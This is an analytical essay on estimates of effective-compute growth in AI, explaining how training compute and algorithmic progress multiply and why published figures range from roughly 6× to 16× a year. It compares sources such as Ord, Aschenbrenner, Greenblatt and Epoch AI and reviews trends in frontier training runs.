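# Why estimates of effective-compute growth range from about 6× to 12× a year

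## What effective compute means and how its growth is calculated

Effective compute combines two sources of AI progress into one number, the computation that developers use to train a model and the efficiency of their methods. Estimates of its growth differ, even though they draw on similar data, much of it from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and the hardware behind them. The philosopher Toby Ord put the growth at about 12× a year in *The Scaling Paradox*, an essay that the research group Forethought published in January 2025. Other analyses imply 6× to 10×; *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, gives 10× as a conservative estimate. The difference compounds over time. Over five years, growth of 6× a year multiplies effective compute by about 7,800, and growth of 12× a year multiplies it by about 249,000.

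### A curve that shifts to the left

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that chips physically carry out to train a model. By the figures Ord uses, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 70 times as many as GPT-3. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods and better data cut the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If a result took nine units of compute last year and takes three this year, algorithmic progress was 3×. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter prefers the term "software progress" because "algorithmic progress" leaves out the contribution of better data.

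The same essay explains the link between the two with a graph. Training compute runs along the horizontal axis and capability up the vertical one, and models built with a given set of methods form a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, so that the old capability now takes less compute. It also means that the old amount of compute now buys more capability. To reach that higher level with the old method, a developer would have had to multiply the training compute by exactly the distance of the shift. Hence the definition:

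effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained since a reference year

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of the reference year. Its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because that is what the older methods would have needed for the same result. In a model for forecasting advanced AI, Epoch AI keeps the two quantities apart as "physical FLOP" and "effective FLOP". The choice of reference year changes the level of effective compute but not its growth, which is simply:

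growth of effective compute = growth of training compute × algorithmic progress

With training compute growing 4× a year and algorithmic progress of 3× a year, Ord's inputs, the product is 12×.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated the growth in effective compute by multiplying two trends. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 25-fold. Researchers had more compute and each unit of it did more, so multiplying the two figures gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute, or about 14× a year over six years.

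They had reason to call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They define effective compute by how much compute the methods of 2012, scaled up, would have needed to reach the capabilities of 2018. But their 25× comes from measuring the reverse, how much less compute newer networks need to reach a 2012 capability. Anson Ho, in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), warns that people often conflate these two measures, although they may differ, and that there are few reliable experiments to settle the matter. On Epoch AI's graph, the two measures agree only if the lines for the old and new methods are parallel. Ho also points out that using "a fixed level of performance" requires the analyst to choose a benchmark and a threshold on it. In computer vision, the choice of threshold alone can make a tenfold difference to the estimated rate at which compute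 requirements halve.

Analysts don't observe algorithmic progress directly, either. They usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate productivity growth. Errors in the two factors can therefore offset each other. An analyst who overstates the growth of training compute will tend to understate algorithmic progress, so the product of the two may still be about right. The errors no longer offset each other in this way when the factors come from different datasets, as they often do.

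The formula can also lead to double-counting. In his February 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines a company that buys more chips, sees the share of their capacity in use drop from 60% to 40%, and restores it to 60% through better engineering. The company might count that as a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But chips carry out more operations at 60% than at 40%, so training compute already includes the gain.

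Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can also mislead these estimates. The small model reaches a known capability with little compute, so the curve of capability against training compute appears to shift left. But Epoch AI notes that this depends on the larger model already existing. If the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation does not let developers spend another 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed that run's capability, which a gain in effective compute should make possible.

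### Halving times, growth factors and orders of magnitude

Published growth figures come in several units. The Epoch AI dashboard *Trends in AI* shows the same growth in frontier training compute as 5× a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

Studies of algorithms tend to report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. A year contains 12/h halving times of h months, and each one doubles efficiency, so the yearly factor is 2^(12/h). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a halving time of roughly 8 months, which gives 2^(12/8), or about 2.8× a year. Conversely, a yearly factor of g implies a halving time of h = 12 × ln 2 / ln g months, so 3× a year means a halving every 7.6 months. Writers commonly round 2.8 to 3. With compute growth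 of 4× a year, this rounding raises the estimate of effective-compute growth from 11.3× to 12×.

Growth rates are easier to combine in orders of magnitude because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Growth of 4× a year is 0.60 orders of magnitude, and 3× is 0.48. They add up to 1.08, and 10^1.08 is 12, so the combined growth is 12× a year.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling or halving time | Orders of magnitude per year |
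|---|---|---|
| 2.8× | 8.0 months | 0.45 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.60 |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 0.78 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 |
| 12× | 3.3 months | 1.08 |

Doubling times are combined by adding their reciprocals and taking the reciprocal of the sum. If training compute doubles every 6 months and algorithmic efficiency every 8, effective compute doubles every 1/(1/6 + 1/8) ≈ 3.4 months. Ho and colleagues use this rule in their estimate, where they treat better methods as if they enlarged both the model and its training data, calculate a doubling time for each, and combine the two.

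Some writers give the time effective compute takes to grow by one order of magnitude, or 10×. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* combines 3× a year from algorithms with 1.4× from better hardware and gets an order of magnitude every 1.6 years. The combined rate is 4.2× a year, or 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, and 1/0.62 is about 1.6. This rate is far below 12× because the example deliberately leaves out growth in spending, which accounts for much of the rise in training compute.

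When annual growth is calculated from a total over many years, the result depends on how many years are counted. Ho and colleagues suggest that effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold between 2014 and 2023, with a million-fold increase from physical compute multiplied by a 22,000-fold increase from algorithms. That is 14× a year over nine years, or just under 11× a year over ten. Ten fits their inputs better, since compute that doubles every six months grows a million-fold in ten years and only about 260,000-fold in nine.

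### What share of the growth comes from algorithms

Ord adds that algorithms supply about 40% of the growth in effective compute. Dividing the logarithm of yearly algorithmic growth (3×) by the logarithm of total growth (12×) gives ln 3 / ln 12 = 1.10 / 2.48, or 44%, which leaves 56% for training compute.

Without logarithms, the split of growth between algorithms and training compute would depend on which improved first. Suppose effective compute starts at 1 unit, better algorithms triple it, and more training compute quadruples it, for a total of 12. If the algorithms improve first, they raise it from 1 to 3, adding 2 of the 11 units gained. If training compute increases first, the algorithms raise it from 4 to 12, adding 8 of the 11. On a logarithmic scale, a tripling adds the same amount in either case, so the split doesn't depend on the order.

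The method works for any set of factors that multiply. Epoch AI used it to divide the growth of training compute among faster chips (1.41× a year), more chips (1.69×) and longer training runs (1.53×), and found that more chips accounted for about 40%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the 2017 network design used in nearly all large language models, was worth about 7× in compute. Its share of the total algorithmic gain of some 20,000× is therefore ln 7 / ln 20,000, or around 20%. The same calculation gives algorithms 42% of Ho and colleagues' 22-billion-fold total, close to the share that follows from Ord's inputs.

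### Which computation counts

Pre-training is the large first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training covers the later stages that shape the model's behaviour and skills, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it answers.

Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training and left out what they call post-training enhancements, such as better fine-tuning or prompts that get a model to reason in steps. An effective-compute estimate that uses their factor of roughly 3× therefore omits some of the improvement that users notice. Later estimates include part of it, but Epoch AI judges that none captures it fully, because companies publish too little about the compute they use for post-training.

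The formula excludes inference compute, though some authors account for it separately. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse multiply 10× annual growth in effective training compute by 2.5× annual growth in inference compute. They use the result, 25×, to approximate the growth of AI's total capacity for research and other thinking. Their estimate of effective-compute growth is the 10×, which is typical, but the 25× is easy to mistake for it.

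### Other quantities quoted as "N× a year"

Growth in effective compute is most often confused with algorithmic progress alone, partly because researchers use "effective compute" for both. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), write that effective compute doubles roughly every nine months, or about 2.5× a year, but they are counting only the contribution of algorithms, with physical compute held constant. Ho and colleagues use the term the same way, and Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) refers to a 3× yearly increase in effective compute "due to algorithmic progress". Without that qualifier, the 3× figure seems to contradict Ord's 12×, although it is one component of it.

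Some estimates of software progress alone are as high as estimates of effective-compute growth. The Epoch AI essay gives a guess of about 10× a year for software progress, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. That matches the effective-compute figure in *From AGI to ASI*, but multiplied by compute growth of 4×, it would imply effective-compute growth of 40× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) also covers only the algorithmic factor, specifically how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

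The price of an AI answer of a given quality has dropped quickly, and cheaper chips, stronger competition and better methods have all contributed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that tries to isolate the effect of better methods. Among models that anyone can download, the price of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, falls 3.22× a year after adjusting for hardware. The paper treats the closeness of this rate to the pre-training figure as agreement between two measurements of efficiency.

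Byrnes, who says he is no expert in the field, thinks the resemblance is an accident. In his view, prices fall mainly because developers distil ever better large models into small ones, which makes answers cheaper without making the large models cheaper to train. The match is weak evidence against him because the 90% interval on the price estimate, 1.54× to 6.75×, is wide enough to agree with most published training figures. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates for training and inference in image recognition, with efficiency doubling every 16 to 17 months for training and every 13 to 15 months for inference, but they had only two comparisons for inference. Whether or not Byrnes is right, the formula uses the compute required for training, which token prices don't measure.

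Growth in the task time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is also quoted as a yearly multiple. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's original estimate had horizons doubling every 7 months, or 3.3× a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's 2026 update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, which is more than 10× a year. Its author finds it "a bit suspicious" that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue all seem to grow about tenfold a year, but leans towards coincidence. Horizons measure what models can do, while effective compute measures what went into them. For some years horizons and physical training compute both grew at 3× to 4× a year, but horizons then sped up, by this account without a matching acceleration in spending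 on compute. Tenfold growth in horizons therefore can't be used as an estimate of growth in effective compute.

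## The published growth figures and the arithmetic behind them

Ord's 12× multiplies two Epoch AI estimates, 4× for training compute and 3× for algorithms. He gives no period or error range for either. The reference list in the Forethought edition cites an Epoch AI trends page dated 2023, which suggests that both figures describe long-run growth rather than growth in the year or two before he wrote.

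The 4× matches the rate Epoch AI found for notable models released between 2010 and 2022. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a later Epoch AI update, recommends 4× to 5×. The 3× is the rounded result of Ho and colleagues, whose data, as MIRI notes, run from 2012 to 2023. Multiplying that 3× by 5×, the top of Epoch AI's range for compute, would have given 15×.

Ord had little need for precision, because his argument was about returns. *The Scaling Paradox* contrasts AI's fast progress over time with its slow progress per unit of resources. His main evidence is the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, which relate a model's loss (its error in predicting the next piece of text) to the resources that went into training it. In those results, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times the compute. If accuracy, a, is the reciprocal of the loss, then

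C = k × a²⁰

where C is training compute and k is a constant. Doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million. Ord brings in the 12× to concede that compute hasn't driven all of the recent progress. The concession is a small one, since in his view better algorithms only make k three times smaller each year and leave the exponent of 20 as it was.

His point still holds at 12×. When C grows 4× in a year and k shrinks 3×, a²⁰ grows 12×, so accuracy grows by the twentieth root of 12, or about 13%. Compute alone would raise it by 7%. At 13% a year, accuracy doubles in 5.6 years. A total of 6× would mean 9% a year and a doubling in 7.7 years. Either way, accuracy improves little for such large increases in resources. The difference between 6× and 12× matters much more to other authors, who use the total to convert between effective compute and calendar time.

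### Totals near tenfold

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner traces two trends, one in compute and one in algorithmic efficiency, each growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (3.2×) a year. Together they increase effective compute about 10× a year. He separately counts the gains from turning a chatbot into an agent, which he calls "unhobbling".

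Rounding alone could account for the difference between his total and Ord's. If each 0.5 was rounded from a value between 0.45 and 0.55, the sum is between 0.9 and 1.1 orders of magnitude, or 7.9× to 12.6× a year. That range includes Ord's 12× (1.08 orders of magnitude) but not 6× (0.78).

Aschenbrenner uses his trends to forecast that the four years after GPT-4 could bring a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which also took four years. By Ord's figures, training compute rose from 4 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that earlier jump, a 5,000-fold increase, or 8.4× a year before counting algorithmic gains. Four years at 10× a year is a 10,000-fold increase including algorithmic gains. At these rates, counting algorithmic gains in both periods, effective compute would grow much less in the second period than in the first. An equal jump would therefore need a large contribution from unhobbling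 or from growth above the trend.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which examines what might follow once AI systems take over AI research, also puts the growth of effective compute at roughly 10× a year. The figure is used there to convert between years of progress and increases in effective compute, so three years is a thousandfold increase and six years a millionfold one. The figure may be popular partly because it makes this conversion easy. At 10× a year, one year of progress is one order of magnitude, and ten years at the pace of 2020–25 is ten.

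Several other pairs of inputs also come out near 10×:

- Erdil and Besiroglu's 2.5× a year for image recognition gives 10× with compute growing 4×.
- Redwood Research published a guess that training compute will grow about 3.5× a year in future, and with 3× for algorithms it gives 10.5×.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a set of experiments on network designs, implies 2.23× a year for large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With compute growing 4×, it gives 8.9×.

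These pairs differ less in their totals than in the shares that come from compute and algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supply 37% of the growth in the 8.9× case and 50% in Aschenbrenner's. The split matters for forecasting because a shortage of chips or money slows compute growth first and may not affect algorithmic progress for a while. Algorithms supply only a fifth of the growth in Hernandez and Brown's older figures, which multiply 8.2× from compute by 1.7× from efficiency to get 14× a year, close to Ord's 12×.

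### What a total of 6× would require

If training compute grows 4× a year, a total of 6× leaves 1.5× for algorithms. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 20.5 months, whereas Ho and colleagues found a halving time of about 8 months for language models. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 1.7× a year is the closest to 1.5×, and would bring the total to 6.8×. But their estimate is for image classifiers up to 2018, which is not enough to support 6× for language models since 2020.

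Pre-training progress of 1.5× a year is possible, because the estimates are very uncertain. Across those that Epoch AI gathers, the error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. For computer vision, estimates range from 0.1 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, and adding 0.6 for compute gives a total of 5× to 40×. But 1.5× is still below the Epoch AI essay's 80% interval for software progress, which starts at 2×, although that interval also covers post-training.

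Effective compute would also grow 6× a year if algorithmic progress stayed at 3× a year and training compute doubled each year. Frontier training compute has grown faster than that, at 5× a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's dashboard, but its growth could slow if it were limited by the supply of chips. The same dashboard shows the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing 2.5× a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate and algorithmic progress continued at 3×, effective compute would grow 7.5× a year.

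### Totals above 12×

*The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, an essay on rapid AI progress and economic growth, uses growth rates of 4.5× a year for training compute since 2010 and 3× a year for algorithms between 2012 and 2023. The product is 13.5×, but the essay gives it as "more than 10x per year". This headline figure looks lower than Ord's, although the product is higher. The essay lists post-training improvements as a separate trend, as Aschenbrenner does with unhobbling.

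Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated growth of 16× a year in May 2025. He started from the same two inputs, 4.5× for compute and 3× for algorithmic progress. He lowered compute growth to 3.5× because part of the past trend came from longer training runs, and he doesn't expect runs to keep getting longer. As a check, he multiplied growth in spending, about 2.6× a year, by growth in the computation each dollar buys, about 1.35×, and again got 3.5×. He then raised algorithmic progress to 4.5×. The 3× figure includes only improvements in predicting text, and he thinks reinforcement learning and better data have improved performance on practical tasks, such as writing software, by more than this measure shows.

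Lowering compute growth alone would have reduced Greenblatt's total from 13.5× to 10.5×, and raising algorithmic progress alone would have increased it to 20×. Together the two changes give 15.75×, which he rounds to 16×. This product doesn't measure growth over any single period, because the compute figure is a forecast and the algorithmic figure describes the previous two years. The algorithmic figure of 4.5× is also rough. Greenblatt says he got it by eyeballing the gains from extra compute and comparing them with the progress he attributes to algorithms, and that he would be sympathetic to substantially higher estimates. With his inputs, algorithms account for 55% of the growth in effective compute, compared with 44% with Ord's.

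The Epoch AI essay's guess of 10× a year for software progress implies far larger totals. Multiplied by the dashboard's 5× a year for training compute, it gives 50× a year, and the essay's 80% interval gives a range of 10× to 250×. The essay doesn't give a total, and its author says his guess might change from day to day. The guess also covers all training compute, including post-training, so multiplying the two figures is valid only if the dashboard's compute series does too.

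The yearly totals marked "arithmetic" in the table are products of the inputs beside them and don't appear in the sources for those inputs. Growth reported in orders of magnitude is converted to yearly multiples.

| Source of the inputs | Period | Training compute | Algorithmic progress | Total | Basis of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 2012–2018 | 8.2× | 1.7× | 14× | Arithmetic, from a stated six-year total |
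| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Trends projected to 2027 | 3.2× | 3.2× | 10× | Arithmetic |
| Ord, January 2025 | Long-run trends | 4× | 3× | 12× | Stated |
| Redwood Research, May 2025 | Future for compute, previous two years for algorithms | 3.5× | 4.5× | 16× | Stated |
| *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* | From 2010 for compute, 2012–2023 for algorithms | 4.5× | 3× | 13.5× | Arithmetic; stated as "more than 10x" |
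| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | Recent trend | – | – | 10× | Stated |
| Epoch AI, network-design experiments | Long-run trends | 4× | 2.23× | 8.9× | Arithmetic |
| Epoch AI, best guess | Since 2020 for compute, recent years for software | 5× | 10× | 50× | Arithmetic |

### If investment stopped outgrowing the economy

The 4.2× a year from the previous section is a projection of how fast effective compute would grow if AI investment settled at a fixed share of GDP, so it doesn't belong in the table.

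To see where it comes from, split the growth of training compute into growth in spending and growth in what each dollar buys. If compute grows 4× a year and hardware gives 1.4× more computation per dollar, spending must be growing about 2.9× a year. Ord's total then has three factors:

2.9 (spending) × 1.4 (hardware) × 3 (algorithms) ≈ 12

If spending stopped growing, the spending factor would be 1 and effective compute would grow 4.2× a year, with algorithms supplying 77% of that growth. Spending held at a fixed share of GDP would still rise with the economy, but a few per cent a year hardly changes the result.

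The result depends on the rates used for hardware and algorithms. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 1.49× a year since 2023, which would raise the total to about 4.5×. With Greenblatt's 4.5× for algorithms and 1.4× for hardware, the total would be 6.3×. So 6× a year is hard to support as a record of recent years, but it is a reasonable forecast for someone who expects spending to level off and believes that algorithms improve faster than Ord assumed.

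The scenario also leaves out two effects. If total investment levelled off but companies put a growing share of it into their largest training runs, the compute behind frontier models would continue to outpace the hardware trend for a time. However, algorithmic progress might not hold at 3× if researchers' compute budgets stopped growing, because they need compute to test new methods.

### What the gap amounts to

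After five years, growth of 12× a year produces 32 times as much effective compute as 6× a year.

| Growth per year | Increase after five years | Years to a thousandfold increase | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× | 1,300× | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 6× | 7,800× | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 10× | 100,000× | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 12× | 249,000× | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 16× | 1,050,000× | 2.5 | 5.0 |

In a February 2025 essay on inference, Ord explains that training compute is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values) times the amount of training data, and that developers who want to minimise training compute usually increase both by the same factor. Five years of growth at 6× a year would therefore be equivalent to using the starting year's methods to train a model 88 times as large on 88 times the data. At 12× a year, both factors would be about 500.

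The last column of the table is relevant to forecasts of what would happen after AI systems automate AI research. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt gives a median estimate that better software would multiply effective compute a millionfold in the first year after full automation. He equates that with about five years of ordinary progress, at around 15× a year. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* borrows his account of what a millionfold increase would achieve, but at 10× a year that increase corresponds to six years of progress. At 6× a year, it would be nearly eight. The same forecast can therefore sound more or less dramatic depending on the growth rate used to convert it into years.

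Greenblatt also suggests that beyond the level of top human experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute might let developers run 3 times as many copies of an AI system, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled, measured against the spread of skill among people in a profession. After five years, growth of 12× a year yields 32 times as much effective compute as growth of 6× a year, a difference of 1.5 orders of magnitude. By his rule, that difference would mean about five times as many copies, each 1.4 times as fast and 1.8 standard deviations more skilled.

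He calls the post more speculative than his usual work and puts "huge error bars" on the skill figure. He bases that figure partly on the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which he estimates at about one standard deviation on exams designed for people, with perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute. By that estimate, five years of growth at 12× a year instead of 6× would put developers ahead by roughly the difference between those two models.

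## How fast training compute has grown and how long that can last

Training compute accounts for a little over half of the growth in Ord's 12× estimate. It should be easier to measure than the rest, since counting operations doesn't require explaining why a model improved. But the companies that train the largest models rarely publish the count, so most commonly cited growth rates are based on Epoch AI's estimates for individual models.

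### Estimating the compute of a single run

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, the estimate takes one line of arithmetic. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to adjust the parameters. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, argue that this backward pass often takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so the total is six:

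training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

When only the hardware is known, analysts estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved in practice. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) assumes that the largest runs of 2024 used about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 3.5 months at 40% utilisation. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total is 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 9.2 million seconds, or 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for one of those runs, xAI's Grok 3, is 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

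The utilisation is often a guess. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, which in this example puts the estimate between 2.8 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The number format can matter even more. Chips work about twice as fast in the lower-precision FP8 format, so a run using it could perform twice as many operations on the same hardware in the same time.

For models without any such details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. This is a problem for studying effective compute, because scores depend on algorithms as well as compute. If a lab's better methods raise its scores with the same number of operations, this approach will count the improvement as extra compute.

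Epoch AI calculates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of estimated training compute against release date. An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor raises the line without changing its slope, but errors that drift over time do change the slope. For instance, Epoch AI found that utilisation rose by about 1.1× a year among the 22 frontier models with utilisation figures, so an analyst who assumed constant utilisation would slightly understate the growth of training compute.

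### Which models and which years

In 2024 Epoch AI recommended an estimate of 4× to 5× a year, which summarises several different fits. It counts a model as "notable" if it has a highly cited paper, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or many users. The "top ten" models were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
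|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top ten | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5× | 3–10× |
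| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5× | 4–6× |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7× | 5–10× |

The 9.5× annual growth for language models mostly reflects catching up with the largest models in other fields. Language models started small, drew level around the time of GPT-3, and then grew about 5× a year. The 5.3× for the top ten models also averages faster growth before 2018 with slower growth afterward. Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown is that early experiments were small for the hardware of the time, so researchers could scale them up easily, but beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters.

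The post-2018 growth rate is 4.2× a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing programs that Epoch AI excluded as outliers, and 3.3× with them. Epoch AI's later table puts both programs below 10²¹ FLOP, less than a translation model from 2016, so they may not be outliers on the newer estimates.

Epoch AI also checked its range by projecting forward from GPT-3. At 4× a year, the largest model would take 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and at 5× it would take 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10²⁵. The data behind the range already included GPT-4, which weakens the check. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI gets growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the top ten. Projections at those rates would have run from 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a ninefold range.

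Later estimates are slightly higher. A fit to 428 notable models released up to September 2025 gives growth of 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×, although the headline figure on the same Epoch AI chart is 4.4×. For language models that ranked in the top five at release, Epoch AI reports 5× a year since 2020, with an interval of 4× to 6×. The newest version of the dashboard, from November 2026, still gives 5× a year.

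The updated trend seems to end in late 2025, so it probably doesn't include the models of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of top-five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take 5.7 years at 5× a year.

A rougher approach is to compare two large models without fitting a trend. The growth rates below are calculated from Epoch AI's compute estimates and release dates.

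| From | To | Increase | Years | Growth per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 (3.1 × 10²³) | GPT-4, March 2023 (2.1 × 10²⁵) | 68× | 2.8 | 4.5× |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 (2.1 × 10²⁶) | 10× | 2.0 | 3.2× |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Grok 4, July 2025 (5.0 × 10²⁶) | 24× | 2.3 | 3.9× |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 1,600× | 5.1 | 4.2× |
| T5-11B, October 2019 (3.3 × 10²²) | Grok 4, July 2025 | 15,000× | 5.7 | 5.4× |

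The last two rows end with the same model and start only seven months apart. T5-11B was the largest language model of 2019 in the table, and GPT-3 took about nine times as much compute, a jump that a calculation starting from GPT-3 leaves out. Fitting a line through the top five models makes the result depend less on the starting model, which is a good reason to prefer Epoch AI's 5× to an estimate from any single pair.

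Over short periods, errors in the compute estimates also matter a lot. If Grok 4 took half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, growth since GPT-4 was 2.9× a year. If it took twice as much, growth was 5.3× a year. With algorithmic progress fixed at 3×, the five rows give effective-compute growth between 10× and 16× a year. The choice of models can therefore change the total by more than the difference between Aschenbrenner's 10× and Ord's 12×.

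### When the best models are not the largest

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had previously increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation.

Developers previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to scale up the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can cut pre-training to $20 million and still spend $2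 million on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training at that scale needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and competitors, particularly Anthropic, were ahead on coding.

Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That works out to growth of at most 1.6× a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 5× a year. Multiplying by 3× a year for algorithmic progress gives less than 5× a year for the effective compute of the best models, which is below every published total. But the 3× covers only pre-training, so this calculation omits the gains from reinforcement learning that let developers manage with smaller runs.

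Developers can't go on substituting post-training for pre-training at this rate. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they can scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up after eight months. Tripling post-training would then double the compute of the whole run. Four months later, post-training would use ten times as much compute as pre-training, and tripling it would nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to roughly its old trend, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

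That forecast is hard to check. Companies have published no training-compute figures for the closed frontier models of 2026, and Epoch AI has little data on such models after early 2025. The largest training run it knows of is still Grok 4's. A growth rate of 5× a year quoted in late 2026 therefore relies on measurements up to 2025 and assumes the trend continued after that.

Distillation also makes "training compute" hard to define, because it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Epoch AI raises the question but doesn't answer it.

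### One run, one company and the world

Because so little information is available about individual training runs, analysts increasingly track each company's computing capacity. OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over time. Measured in electrical power, it had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. After accounting for better chips, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of those two years, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

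This is a different and much larger quantity than the compute used in a single training run. If OpenAI had devoted all 1.7 million to one run, at 40% utilisation for 3.5 months, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 13 times Grok 4 (own calculation). But about half of its compute in 2025 went to answering users. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which in 2024 used more of OpenAI's research compute than final training runs did. Anthropic's spending in 2025 was split similarly, with $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for inference, according to figures Epoch AI uses.

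A company's total compute can grow while its largest training run shrinks. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but that year it trained GPT-5 with less compute than it had used for GPT-4.5.

The world's AI computing capacity is growing more slowly than the leading labs' capacity. The installed stock of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

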